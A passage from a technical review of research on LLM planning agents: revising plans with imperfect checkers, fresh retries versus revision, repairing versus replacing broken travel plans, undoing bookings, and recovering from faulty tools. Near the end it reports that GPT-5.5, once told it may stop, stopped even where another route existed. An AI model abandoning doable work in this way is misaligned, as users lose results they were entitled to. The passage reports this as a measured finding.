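The estimates become unreliable when the checker can hardly tell good plans from bad. Wu and colleagues measure this ability as J = 1 − ρ0 − ρ1, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts good and bad plans equally often. When J is near 0, they propose a fallback, VRR-Guard, which keeps the existing plan unless a new one receives at least five more of the eight votes.

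The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct. The first three rows use GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and the last uses BFCL, a test of calling software tools. None of the paper's tasks resembles planning a trip.

| Setting | J | No repair | Five repairs, whatever the verdict | Stopping rule | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, normal conditions | 0.39 | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
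| Qwen2.5-3B, stress test | 0.46 | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, stress test | 0.03 | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tool calls | 0.07 | 81.2 | 37.2 | 78.2 | 81.0 |

In the stress test, the reviser received an altered copy of the problem, while the checker and the final scoring used the original. In one case, the first answer, $75, was correct, but only four of the eight votes approved it. The reviser, whose copy said "every 17 minutes" instead of "every 10 minutes", then answered $40, and six votes approved that. An orchestrator that passes a specialist the wrong budget could cause the same kind of error.

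The paper's headline result is the 60.6-point gain over five fixed repairs in the second row. Delivering the first answers unrevised would have gained 58.4 points, so nearly all of the improvement comes from avoiding the harm done by the five repairs. The remaining 2.2 points could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from −0.4 to +4.8). The five-repair baseline is also unusually weak, because it rewrites even the answers the checker has approved. An ordinary loop that stops when most votes approve scored 69.0%, about 3 points less than the new rule.

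Wu and colleagues also argue that a better checker can't remove the danger. With a much better one (J = 0.805), five repairs still lowered the success rate from 72.7% to 9.7%. But that procedure doesn't use the checker's verdicts, so a better checker couldn't have prevented the drop.

Under normal conditions, the same small model fixed 42% of its wrong answers in the first round and spoiled only 2% of its right ones. The threshold was therefore 0.95, and five repairs beat the more cautious methods. A travel planner whose reviser has the correct request may be closer to this case than to the stress test, but nobody seems to have measured such a planner's fix and spoil rates.

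The rule also depends on rates from the first round. In another test, Wu and colleagues cut the first answers short, so that early repairs helped, and altered the problem from the third round on. Following the rule scored 69%, while stopping after the second round would have scored 87%.

### Would a fresh attempt do better?

The money for another revision could instead buy a new plan. With a perfect checker, revising a failed plan is in principle better if r, the chance of fixing it, exceeds p, the chance that a new plan is valid. If p is 0.25, four independent attempts with the same checker give at least one valid plan with probability 1 − 0.75⁴, or 0.68.

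An imperfect checker makes retries much less useful. With the checker from the example, only 47% of accepted plans would be valid, so four attempts would succeed about 43% of the time, and no number of attempts could raise this above 47%. The checker's errors also affect whether it is better to replace a rejected plan or revise it. For the planner whose first plans are valid 50% of the time, replacement gives 62.5 valid plans out of 100 and revision gives 59. For a planner whose first plans are valid 25% of the time, replacement gives 34.4 and revision gives 43.5.

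All these retry figures assume that attempts are independent. Retries help less if the planner tends to fail on the same trips each time.

The closest test on planning comes from Google DeepMind. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) let Gemini 1.5 Flash write up to 800 candidate plans per problem and used a program to check each one. One method wrote every plan from scratch. Another started with ten plans and used the program's feedback to revise each for up to 80 turns. The table shows success rates and average costs per problem.

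| | One attempt | Fresh attempts | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner, information supplied (180 trips) | 5.6% | 55.6%, $0.47 | 82.8%, $2.75 |
| Trips through several cities (320) | 20.6% | 77.2%, $0.10 | 74.4%, $3.23 |
| Scheduling meetings (500) | 20.8% | 69.4%, $0.39 | 62.0%, $2.53 |

Revision did clearly better than fresh attempts on TravelPlanner, clearly worse on planning meetings, and about as well on planning trips through several cities. Lee and colleagues suggest that revision did better on TravelPlanner because the prompt left out some commonsense rules, such as the ban on repeating a restaurant, and the checker's feedback supplied them to the reviser. Fresh attempts never received that feedback.

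Revision and fresh attempts had the same limit on the number of plans, but not on spending. Revision cost six times as much on TravelPlanner and about 32 times as much on the multi-city trips, mainly because the model had to reread far more text. The experiment therefore doesn't show what fresh attempts could have achieved for $2.75.

Lee and colleagues got the best results from a mixture of the two methods, which they call Mind Evolution. It keeps a varied pool of plans and has the model combine and revise the more promising ones. It solved 95.6% of the 180 TravelPlanner trips at $0.29 each, and 95.2% of the 1,000 test trips. In a slightly simpler version, hiding the checker's written feedback from the model lowered success on the 180 trips from 91.1% to 76.1%. These scores have the same limitation as the solver's 93.9%, because the checking program contained the benchmark's rules.

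### Retries when the checker is weaker

Fresh attempts are harder to use when actions can't be undone. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 160 tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, where each action changes the state of the apps. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 tasks in an ordinary run. When it drafted two plans, chose one and carried it out, it completed 82. When it reviewed its own progress after every two turns, it completed only 55, at about one and a half times the cost. The reviews gained 11 tasks and lost 34, a difference too large to put down to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 148 tasks in a single run at about $0.10 each, so a better model helped much more than either use of extra computation.

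Choosing among several attempts can also lose good ones. Five models in the same study each wrote three programs for each of 100 problems. When each model judged its own programs, 376 of the 500 final choices were correct. Choosing among the same programs by running the examples that came with each problem raised this to 453. Most of the judges' losses came from failures to return a usable answer, and keeping the first program in those cases gave 437. A planner should likewise keep its last complete plan in case a later step fails.

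Making several attempts can give worse results than making one if the method for choosing among them is poor. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on writing database queries. Sampling three queries and keeping the first that returned any result scored 0.467, lower than the 0.527 for a single attempt. Revision with checks against the database scored 0.542.

Whether describing an error helps more than just trying again seems to depend on the model. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four models up to three more attempts at sliding-tile puzzles they had failed. In the control condition, the model continued from its last valid position without being told about its mistake. GPT-5-Thinking went from 30% to 68% when given a description of its error and the length of the shortest solution. A travel planner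 would not know that length. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini peaked at 18%, and both reached that figure in the control condition. With only 50 puzzles, small differences mean little.

Showing small models their failed attempt can make retries less successful. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave three coding models up to eight retries on 378 programming tasks. The smallest model solved 74.9% when it started afresh each time and 68.8% when it saw its failed program and the test results. The largest, with seven billion parameters, solved 82.0% and 81.0% respectively. When the models saw their failed program, they returned a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh. An orchestrator that shows a weak model its failed plan may likewise get almost the same plan back. The harm shrank as the models improved, so it may not apply to current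 large models.

Other comparisons on programming and tool use disagree. In *InteractBench* (2026), five rounds of revision solved fewer programming problems than five fresh attempts. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), revision used 11–54% fewer tokens than fresh attempts, though the two methods also used different randomness settings. For agents that call tools, *RubricRefine* (2026) reports that one revision aimed at specific faults improved results more than four extra candidates did when scored against the same list of requirements.

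The number of attempts allowed may matter too. On competition mathematics, *ReAPO* (2026) found that when only a few attempts were allowed, starting fresh worked slightly better than giving each failed attempt a second try. With thousands of attempts, starting fresh needed about 1.7 times as many answers to reach the same success rate.

### Choosing a limit

According to *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026), software repair tools usually stop after a fixed number of attempts, often three or five, and their developers often give no evidence for the choice. A small limit is probably sensible anyway. In Verma's tests, about half of the possible gain came in the first two retries and almost none after the seventh. The tool-using agents in *RubricRefine* stopped improving after the second round, and ATLAS, the travel planner described earlier, got most of its gain from the first round of checking.

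Some systems stop revising when progress slows. The travel planner in *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* stops after five revisions, after 300 seconds, or when a revision raises its evaluation score by less than five points. Stopping when the score levels off saves money, but it works well only if the score is accurate. In Wu and colleagues' stress test, some repairs turned a right answer into a wrong one, and in 24% of those cases most of the eight votes approved the new answer.

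Zhang trained small classifiers to predict from the first answer whether a revision will help, using signals such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about causes, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and revising selectively produced none of that gain. Zhang describes these results as exploratory.

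Developers can also measure what works in their own system, though this takes more runs than they might expect. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) restarted agents from saved points and compared ways of continuing. In all six planning comparisons, choosing the action that had won a single trial did slightly worse than always verifying the current result. In simulations, their statistical test usually identified the best action after 128 runs of each if it led by 40 points, but almost never did if it led by 6 points, even after 512 runs of each.

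Deciding what to do next also takes computation. In a small experiment in *TRIAGE* (2026), models could revise their plan for a set of mathematics problems after attempting each one. Kimi K2.5 wrote about twice as much text on re-planning as its entire budget allowed for solving the problems.

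## Should a broken plan be repaired or replaced?

A planner should usually try to repair a broken plan first and replace it only if the repair fails a check. In a comparison on travel plans, a repair program and a solver that planned from scratch succeeded almost equally often after one booking fell through, but the repairs kept about 93% of the original trip, compared with only 65% for the new plans. When several bookings fell through at once, the two methods mostly failed on different trips, so using one as a backup for the other could have rescued nearly all the trips.

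### Why the amount of change matters

So far, the $900 trip has existed only as a draft, which the orchestrator can change using only computation. Once the traveller has booked, a change can also cost money and affect other bookings. Suppose the airline cancels the $380 flight and only the $420 one is left. A different hotel at $270 would bring the total to $890, but if cancelling the old hotel costs $50, the traveller pays $940. A friend may also have booked a room in the old hotel, or another agent may have ordered a taxi to it. A checker given only the new itinerary would approve it, because the itinerary doesn't show the cancellation fee, the friend's room or the taxi.

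Plan stability is how closely a new plan resembles the one it replaces. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared repairing an existing plan with planning from scratch, and found that repair changed less of the plan and could also be more efficient. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) reports that in one set of the 2006 tests, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the plan's first step, while planning from scratch changed 66.0%.

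Saving computation is a less dependable reason to repair. Tewari cites a 1995 proof by Nebel and Koehler that, in the worst case, reusing a plan takes no less computation than making a new one. *Case-Based Merging Techniques in OAKPLAN* (2013), on planning students' routes through course material, reports that after large changes, fixing an old route took more effort than building a new one. But the new routes were very different from the old ones, and students and teachers don't want a completely new route because of a small change.

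The number of changes is only a rough measure of the disruption they cause. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) distinguishes similarity between plans from the commitments agents have made to one another. For example, moving a dinner that three friends have agreed to attend is more disruptive than swapping five museum visits nobody else knows about.

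### One cancelled booking

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of revising trips from the TREK benchmark after flights, hotels or attractions became unavailable. A different team developed the Behavior Forest planner.

- **Full replacement.** A language model extracts the traveller's requirements in a single call. A solver then looks for a valid trip, checking up to 25 combinations of flights, hotels and other items, and makes no use of the old plan.
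- **Hierarchical repair.** IPyHOPPER, a classical program with no language model, arranges the old itinerary as a tree of tasks and sub-tasks. It simulates the trip to find the step that fails, replaces the task above it, and moves up to a larger task if that doesn't work.
- **Local editing.** A language model adds, replaces or deletes single items and leaves the rest alone. It gets two rounds for one disruption and an extra round for each further one.

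The first test had 500 trips with one disruption each. A valid revision existed for 375 of them. In the other 125, a hotel the traveller required was unavailable, so the right response was to report that no valid trip existed. The last two columns cover only successful repairs.

| Method | Language model | Right outcome (500) | Repaired (375) | Correctly refused (125) | Edits | Plan kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
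| Full replacement | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 96.0% | 100% | 6.6 | 65% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 90.1% | 68% | 6.6 | 65% |
| | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0% | 88.5% | 98.4% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Hierarchical repair | None | 96.8% | 95.7% | 100% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Local editing | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 100% | 1.0 | 93% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 84.8% | 100% | 1.0 | 92% |
| | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0% | 73.3% | 48% | 1.0 | 92% |

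The best two systems tied on success, since 97.0% and 96.8% differ by a single trip. But on the 346 trips that both repaired, full replacement made 6.8 edits on average, while hierarchical repair made 1.0.

The tie depended on using Gemini. With DeepSeek, full replacement failed to recognise 40 of the 125 impossible trips. The solver's code was the same for every model, so the difference must come from the step in which the language model turns the request into requirements.

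The solver also made many edits because nothing in its instructions rewarded keeping the old bookings. A developer could tell it to choose the valid trip with the fewest changes. Yuan and colleagues define the ideal revision this way, but they didn't build it into the solver. Their result shows how much a planner changes without that instruction, and adding it might greatly reduce the number of edits.

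### Several cancelled bookings

The second test had 200 trips on which two or three bookings failed at the same time. All of them had a valid revision.

| Method | Language model | Repaired (200) | Repaired when flight, hotel and attraction all failed (50) | Edits | Plan kept | Tokens per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | Gemini | 93.0% | 46 | 9.1 | 57% | 1,594 |
| | DeepSeek | 85.5% | 40 | 9.1 | 57% | 1,086 |
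| | Qwen | 84.0% | 40 | 9.0 | 57% | 1,173 |
| Hierarchical repair | None | 89.0% | 41 | 2.2 | 87% | 0 |
| Local editing | Gemini | 67.0% | 19 | 2.1 | 86% | 67,631 |
| | DeepSeek | 75.5% | 32 | 2.2 | 87% | 34,843 |
| | Qwen | 67.0% | 24 | 2.2 | 86% | 39,182 |

Full replacement with Gemini fixed 186 trips, and hierarchical repair fixed 178. Both methods fixed 167 of the same trips, while full replacement alone fixed 19 and hierarchical repair alone fixed 11. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20).

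Between them, the two methods fixed 197 of the 200 trips, and 373 of the 375 repairable trips in the first test. A system that tried repair first and called the solver only when the repaired plan failed a check could have fixed almost every trip, with few changes to most of them. It would need a reliable checker to detect failed repairs.

Every successful repair in the test changed only the items that had become unavailable, and none spread to another booking. Any revision has to change at least the unavailable items. For the trips that hierarchical repair fixed, that minimum averages 2.230 edits, which is exactly the average that Yuan and colleagues report. The local editor's averages also match its minimum. The $900 trip could need a repair that spreads, if a new flight cost too much and the hotel had to change to pay for it.

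It also follows that swapping the broken items was enough to fix at least 178 trips. The local editor fixed only 134 to 151, so it missed a suitable swap on at least 27. It failed on those trips because it searched poorly, not because it was limited to local changes.

Even after a single disruption, Gemini used about 17 times as many tokens to edit the plan as to replace it through the solver. Hierarchical repair used no tokens and typically took about two seconds. With several disruptions, it reached its 300-second limit on 12 trips. Those trips account for 18 of the 20 seconds in its average time, and the others took about 2.4 seconds on average. Stopping the repair much sooner and then calling the solver would probably have avoided most of the waiting.

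Yuan and colleagues warn that the methods differed in feedback, candidate options and computation limits, as well as in how much of the plan they could change. All the disruptions arrived at once, before the traveller had set off, and cancelling a booking cost nothing.

### Tewari's threshold

Tewari proposes a rule for choosing between repair, replacement and giving up. It is a theory with no experiments on working agents, and its author works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI. The three choices have these pay-offs:

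repair = V − Δ(d) − c(repair, d) − σ · D(repair, d)

replacement = V − c(replacement) − σ · D(replacement)

giving up = W

Here V is the value of the best new plan, and d is the depth of the damage, the share of remaining steps that are broken or depend on a broken step. Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is than the best new one. The c terms are the value lost to computing each revision, the D terms are the amounts of change, and σ is the total loss that one unit of change causes for everyone who relies on the plan. W is the value of the alternative, such as handing the problem to a person.

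As damage gets deeper, repair becomes less valuable, while the value of replacement stays the same. If the two values cross, the planner should repair damage shallower than the crossing point and replace the plan if the damage is deeper. With the example parameters behind most of Tewari's diagrams, they cross at a depth of about 32% with no penalty for change (σ = 0) and about 65% at σ = 0.25. If σ is above about 0.67, repair is better than replacement at any depth. If giving up is worth more than a fresh plan, the planner should repair shallow damage and otherwise give up.

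The model also shows how expensive changes must be for a worse plan to be worth keeping. Suppose the repaired trip is worth $30 less to the traveller than the best new one, and computation costs almost nothing. In Yuan and colleagues' first test, full replacement made about 5.6 more edits than repair. The repaired trip is then the better choice if each additional change costs more than about $5.30, which is less than many cancellation fees.

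If making a new plan takes no effort, the only reason to keep a damaged one is that others rely on it. An orchestrator that considers only the quality of the plan would then rewrite the trip after every small disturbance, so Tewari proposes penalizing it for each change.

Most of this follows directly from the assumptions. Tewari assumes that deeper damage makes repair more expensive, requires more changes and leaves a worse plan. Tewari also assumes that repair never changes more than replacement does, and that repairing a completely destroyed plan is no better than starting again, apart from the cost of change. Repair therefore becomes less attractive as damage deepens, while the value of replacement stays the same, so the better choice can switch only once. The paper reports 1.6 million numerical checks without a violation, but they test the algebra, not whether real planners behave this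 way.

The assumption about resource use doesn't fit the local editor, which used far more tokens to change one item than the solver method used to replace the whole trip. For a system like that, the main argument for repair is that it changes less of the plan. Tewari compares the theory with Yuan and colleagues' results, but places them on the diagram by judgement, without fitting any of the model's values, so the agreement is weak evidence for the theory.

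Two extensions could matter for trips that go wrong repeatedly. In the first, each repair adds "patch debt", which makes the plan harder to run, until a rebuild is worthwhile. Tewari assumes that repairs add this debt, but a repair that tidied up the plan could reduce it. In the second, the planner works out how deep the damage goes before choosing between repair and replacement. This is worth doing only if the answer could change the decision, so the planner can skip it when the damage is almost certainly deep.

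### How far one broken step spreads

The depth of the damage depends on how the plan's steps are connected. If one step breaks at random, the average number of steps that need another look is

1 + R(G) / n

where n is the number of steps and R(G) is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or through steps in between. The 1 is the broken step itself, and R(G) / n is the average number of steps that depend on it.

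In a single chain of 12 steps, all 66 pairs count, so a fault affects an average of 1 + 66/12 = 6.5 steps, or 54% of the plan. Three separate chains of four steps have six pairs each, so the average is 1 + 18/12 = 2.5 steps, or 21%. If all 12 steps are independent, a fault affects only the broken step. With the 32% threshold from the example above, a plan with average damage would be replaced if it were a single chain and repaired in the other two cases. The damage also depends on where the fault is, since breaking the last step of a chain affects no other step.

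The formula often overstates the damage, because a good substitute can leave the later steps intact. If a new flight lands at about the same time as the old one, the hotel and the dinner can stay. All of Yuan and colleagues' successful repairs used substitutes like this. Tewari therefore treats the formula's result as an upper limit.

However, the figure can be too low when steps share a budget. A more expensive flight can force the traveller to change hotels, but a plan graph may contain no arrow between the two, because the hotel doesn't depend on the flight's price in the way that check-in depends on arriving. A planner that used only the graph to decide what to reopen would miss this connection.

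### Keeping the repair local

A system that repairs plans has to decide which part to change, and that isn't always the step that failed. For example, a restaurant booking may fail because the flight lands too late. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) describes a planner that rewrites only a selected part of a failed plan and keeps the text before and after it, though that text may no longer fit the new part. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), repair that provably satisfies every constraint is still an open problem for these agents, because repair programs need formal plans and language models write ordinary prose.

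Geng and Chang (2025), in *ALAS*, describe a multi-agent planner that starts with a small repair and widens it if necessary:

1. The planner writes a plan, and the system saves it in a log that keeps every version.
2. A separate validator checks the plan. It sees a short extract from the log and none of the planner's conversation, so it can't simply take over the planner's reasoning.
3. If the check fails, a repairer edits the smallest affected part.
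4. The validator checks the edited part. If it passes, the system saves a new version.
5. If it fails, the repairer takes on a larger part. Once that becomes too expensive, the system makes a new plan.

The saved versions also serve as restore points, so a bad repair needn't destroy a plan that was partly sound.

Geng and Chang tested ALAS on job-shop scheduling, where each job is a series of operations on particular machines and a machine can handle only one operation at a time. The aim is to finish all jobs as early as possible. In a worked example with five jobs and three machines, one machine breaks down from time 5 to time 8. The repairer delays the operations on that machine, then the operations on the other two machines that have to wait for them. The schedule ends at 22 instead of 19, a delay as long as the breakdown itself.

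The main results come from 45 larger problems in five benchmark sets and concern correcting draft schedules, not reacting to breakdowns. The table shows the share of problems for which each system returned a result.

| Language model | Model alone | Best of four agent frameworks | ALAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.4% | 37.8% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.3% | not tested | 11.1% |
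| Gemini 2.5 | 6.7% | not tested | 6.7% |

With GPT-4o, ALAS clearly beat the agent frameworks but solved one fewer problem than the model alone. With Claude, ALAS did much better than the model alone.

The paper's headline success rate is 83.7%, which no single version of ALAS achieved. Geng and Chang took the best version for each of the five benchmark sets and averaged their percentages, although the sets differ in size. Together, these versions solved 35 of the 45 problems, or 77.8%. Choosing the best single model for each set in the same way gives 32 of 45, three fewer than ALAS.

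Tests that removed parts of ALAS give stronger evidence that those parts help. With GPT-4o, the "optimal rate", a score for schedule quality, fell from 98.1% to 45.4% without repair and to 25.4% without validation. This rate can't be a share of all problems, since ALAS with DeepSeek scored 98.7% while returning results for only 11.1% of them. Both the validator and the repairer were ordinary code in these tests, so the gains don't show that a language model could do either job as well.

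ALAS used 52% fewer tokens than the average agent framework and cost 61% less. Much of that difference comes from one framework, AutoGen, which used a very large number of tokens. Two others, CrewAI and OpenAI Swarm, used fewer tokens than ALAS.

One log in the appendix shows where local repair stops working. The draft schedule had 88 violations, which five rounds of repair reduced to 76, 28, 10, 6 and then 2. The result still failed, partly because three of the 20 jobs were missing altogether. The draft contained only 244 of the 300 operations it needed, and the repairer could move operations but not add them. ALAS then tried to make a new plan, but the run stopped with a warning that a person might have to step in. Checking for missing jobs at the start could have sent this draft straight back to the planner.

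### Undoing what has already happened

Restoring an earlier version of a plan doesn't undo actions already taken, such as booking a hotel. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) addresses this with the "saga", a method from 1987 database research. A saga splits a long transaction into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action that reverses its effects. If step T(3) fails after T(1) and T(2) have finished, the system runs their compensating actions in reverse order, C(2) and then C(1).

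Their example is a $5,000 trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The system books the outward flight, the Berlin hotel, the train, the Cologne hotel and the return flight, and each booking has its own cancellation procedure. Cancelling the outward flight means releasing the seat, requesting the refund, returning the money to the budget and reconsidering the hotel and train. Recovery has five steps:

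1. A validation agent detects the failure.
2. A coordinator works out which bookings depend on the failed one.
3. It cancels the affected bookings in reverse order.
4. The validation agent checks that the records are consistent again.
5. The system plans the affected part anew.

A record of completed actions is useful even if the system replaces the whole plan. In one test, friends have to reach a wedding by 3 p.m., and at 1 p.m. an accident triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1 wrote a new plan in which Pat set off for the airport just after 1 p.m., although Pat had arrived there at 12:40. GPT-o1 correctly accounted for the 10 minutes Pat had already driven of the 40-minute trip back, so the remaining 30 minutes became 90 and the group would arrive at 2:30.

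The evidence for SagaLLM itself is thin. Chang and Geng work through four planning problems and report no success rates. They say that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but they also describe GPT-o1's plan as feasible. The experiments date from March 2025, and newer models may be less likely to change past events when they re-plan.

SagaLLM also relies on a language model to find how to undo each action and the details the undo step needs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises this because the model can invent either. STRATUS, another system with an undo agent, keeps a running list of the actions it has carried out, according to *POLAR* (2026).

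Some actions, such as payments and messages, often can't be literally undone, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026). Only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed included a way to roll back changes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions in advance as fully reversible, partly reversible or irreversible, and requiring explicit permission for the irreversible ones. A travel planner, for example, could ask the traveller before booking a non-refundable hotel.

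SagaLLM's recovery process is also risky because it cancels the affected bookings before looking for new ones. If it finds no valid trip, the traveller may have lost a hotel that was still usable. When there is time, a planner could find and check the new trip, with cancellation fees included in the budget, before cancelling the bookings that have to change.

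## Do agents notice and recover from failed tools?

Agents usually notice when a tool fails with an error message, but they often miss a tool that returns wrong data in the right format. On the ToolMaze benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when every tool worked, 49% when a tool reported a temporary error, and about 6% when a tool returned wrong data. Warning in the prompt that tools might fail helped a good deal, but a large gap remained. These results come from single agents. Fewer tests cover orchestrators, and those tests suggest that a specialist's summary can hide a fault from the orchestrator.

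Suppose the flight search for the $900 trip returns an old price of $240 for a flight that now costs $420. The draft then totals $740, and a coded budget checker approves it because it uses the same outdated price. Failures that produce an error message are much easier to deal with, as when Toyota's trip planner couldn't find "TYT Infor Lab".

### How ToolMaze works

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks with 270 simulated tools for travel, finance, shopping and other everyday work. To build each task, a language model first arranges tools in a graph where one tool's output feeds the next. The researchers list every valid path through the graph before a model writes a matching request, such as one for Apple's share price in euros. Another model reconstructs the graph from the request alone, and the task stays in the benchmark only if the two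 graphs match.

The tasks come in four levels of 100 each:

- a chain of about five calls with no alternatives
- a chain in which another tool, or a few smaller steps, can replace one tool
- a chain in which one series of calls can replace another
- a longer task of about 11 calls with several such choices

Each task runs once without faults and once with each of four kinds of fault:

| | Temporary | Lasting |
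|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | The tool reports, for example, that the service is unavailable. Calling it again works. | The tool reports, for example, that it no longer exists. The agent must find another route or stop. |
| **Silent** | The tool returns wrong data once. Calling it again gives the right data. | The tool returns wrong data every time. The agent must find another route or stop. |

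When several tools can do the same job, the fault affects whichever one the agent tries first, so an agent can't avoid it by luck. A language model wrote the silent faults and was told to make them obvious to any reader. Examples include a negative price, weather for Tokyo when the request was for Beijing, and a completed booking without a confirmation number. An outdated but believable flight price would probably be harder to spot.

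Zhu and colleagues report the success rate and two other measures. The recovery rate covers only runs that met a fault. It is the share in which the agent responded correctly, by trying again, taking another route, or stopping if no route was left. The recovery cost should show how many calls the agent wasted after the fault:

cost = 1 − (fewest calls needed ÷ calls made)

A failed run is assigned a cost of 1, however few calls it made, so the average cost mostly reflects the failure rate. With announced temporary faults, for example, Claude failed 51% of the tasks and had an average cost of 0.49. The high costs under silent faults therefore can't show that agents make many unnecessary calls, although Zhu and colleagues draw that conclusion from them.

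### Results with and without a warning

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that warned about faults. The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of them completed successfully under each prompt. Each figure covers 400 tasks, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a difference of more than about 7 percentage points.

| Model | No fault | Announced, temporary | Announced, lasting | Silent, temporary | Silent, lasting | Average under faults |
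|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 75.5 | 27.0 → 39.5 | 5.8 → 27.8 | 6.0 → 25.3 | 21.9 → 42.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.3 → 68.8 | 59.8 → 65.3 | 30.0 → 42.5 | 6.8 → 43.3 | 9.0 → 34.0 | 26.4 → 46.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.8 → 68.0 | 68.0 → 71.3 | 34.8 → 46.8 | 12.0 → 25.5 | 9.8 → 19.8 | 31.1 → 40.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8 → 74.8 | 60.0 → 66.3 | 32.5 → 37.0 | 8.0 → 14.8 | 8.5 → 17.0 | 27.3 → 33.8 |
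| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 → 55.5 | 36.5 → 44.3 | 22.8 → 25.3 | 9.5 → 9.3 | 7.3 → 9.0 | 19.0 → 21.9 |

Claude fell from 77% to 49% with announced temporary faults, an unusually large drop. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost less than 2 points, and GPT-5.5 less than 3. Calling the tool again would have resolved these faults, and ordinary software can do that automatically whenever a service reports that it is temporarily unavailable. A fixed workflow with a retry rule could therefore handle them without re-planning.

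Silent faults greatly lowered every model's scores on ToolMaze, which measures noticing a fault and responding correctly together. The low scores therefore don't mean that the models overlooked nearly all of the faults. In one of the paper's case studies, the agent recognised that the data was corrupt but still called the next tool, which counted as a failure.

The warning said that tools might fail or return unexpected data, and told the agent to consider whether fields were missing and whether the values made sense. It added that other combinations of tools might work and that, if none did, the agent could stop and report the problem. The experiment therefore tests both telling a model to watch for failure and giving it permission to stop. The ordinary prompt told agents to complete every sub-task and never mentioned stopping, although stopping was the right response to a lasting fault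 in the 100 tasks without alternatives.

That permission accounts for all of Gemini's gain on announced lasting faults. Its success rate on the tasks without alternatives rose from 9% to 60%, while its successes on the other 300 tasks barely changed, from 111 without the warning to 110 with it. Claude did get better at finding other routes, since its successes on the same 300 tasks rose from 102 to 137. GPT-5.5 may have become too ready to stop. Its recovery rate from announced lasting faults rose from about 19% to 86% on tasks without alternatives, but fell from 11% to 5% where it could have switched to another series of calls.

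For silent faults, the warning clearly helped agents succeed as well as allowing them to stop. When the wrong data was temporary, the warning raised Gemini's successes on the 300 tasks with alternatives from 25 to 132, and Claude's from 23 to 103. But it named missing fields and unreasonable values, which were among the errors the researchers planted, so it may help less with other errors.

The abstract overstates the problem by calling re-planning a bottleneck "unaddressed by model scaling or prompting". The main text describes prompting as a partial remedy, which fits the results better. Adding one set of warning instructions nearly doubled Claude's average success under faults. With the warning, Claude did almost as well with announced temporary faults as with none, but no model in the table exceeded 44% success with silent faults.

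It's less certain that the warning is harmless when the tools work. Without faults, success changed by at most 3.5 points for any model, but the paper is inconsistent about which prompt these runs used. Its tables label the second set of fault-free runs as using the warning. According to its description of the experiment, however, the warning replaced the ordinary prompt only in runs with faults. If the description is right, both fault-free sets used the same prompt, so comparing them can't show whether the warning causes false alarms.

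The claim about scaling is based on six open models. For each tenfold increase in size, success without faults rose by about 18 points and the recovery rate by about 5. The models come from different families, though, and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did no better without faults than the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) offers a closer comparison, between two sizes of gpt-oss. Injected faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one. Agents handled faults better in some of that study's three software frameworks than in others, so the code around the model seems to matter too.

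### Noticing is only the first step

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents noticed faults separately from whether they recovered, in 1,920 runs with six models. A model judge read what the agent wrote after the faulty call and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so for 91.3% of announced faults and 58.8% of silent ones, but also for 26.8% of successful calls, so the 58.8% overstates how well they recognised wrong data. In *AgentCheck* (2026), agents passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests when a tool call failed, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when the data was faulty.

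More re-planning didn't lead to more recovery in Kraishan's experiment. Reasoning models changed their next action after a fault about 10 percentage points more often than ordinary models from the same families, but noticed faults about 9 percentage points less often. Both groups recovered at about the same rate.

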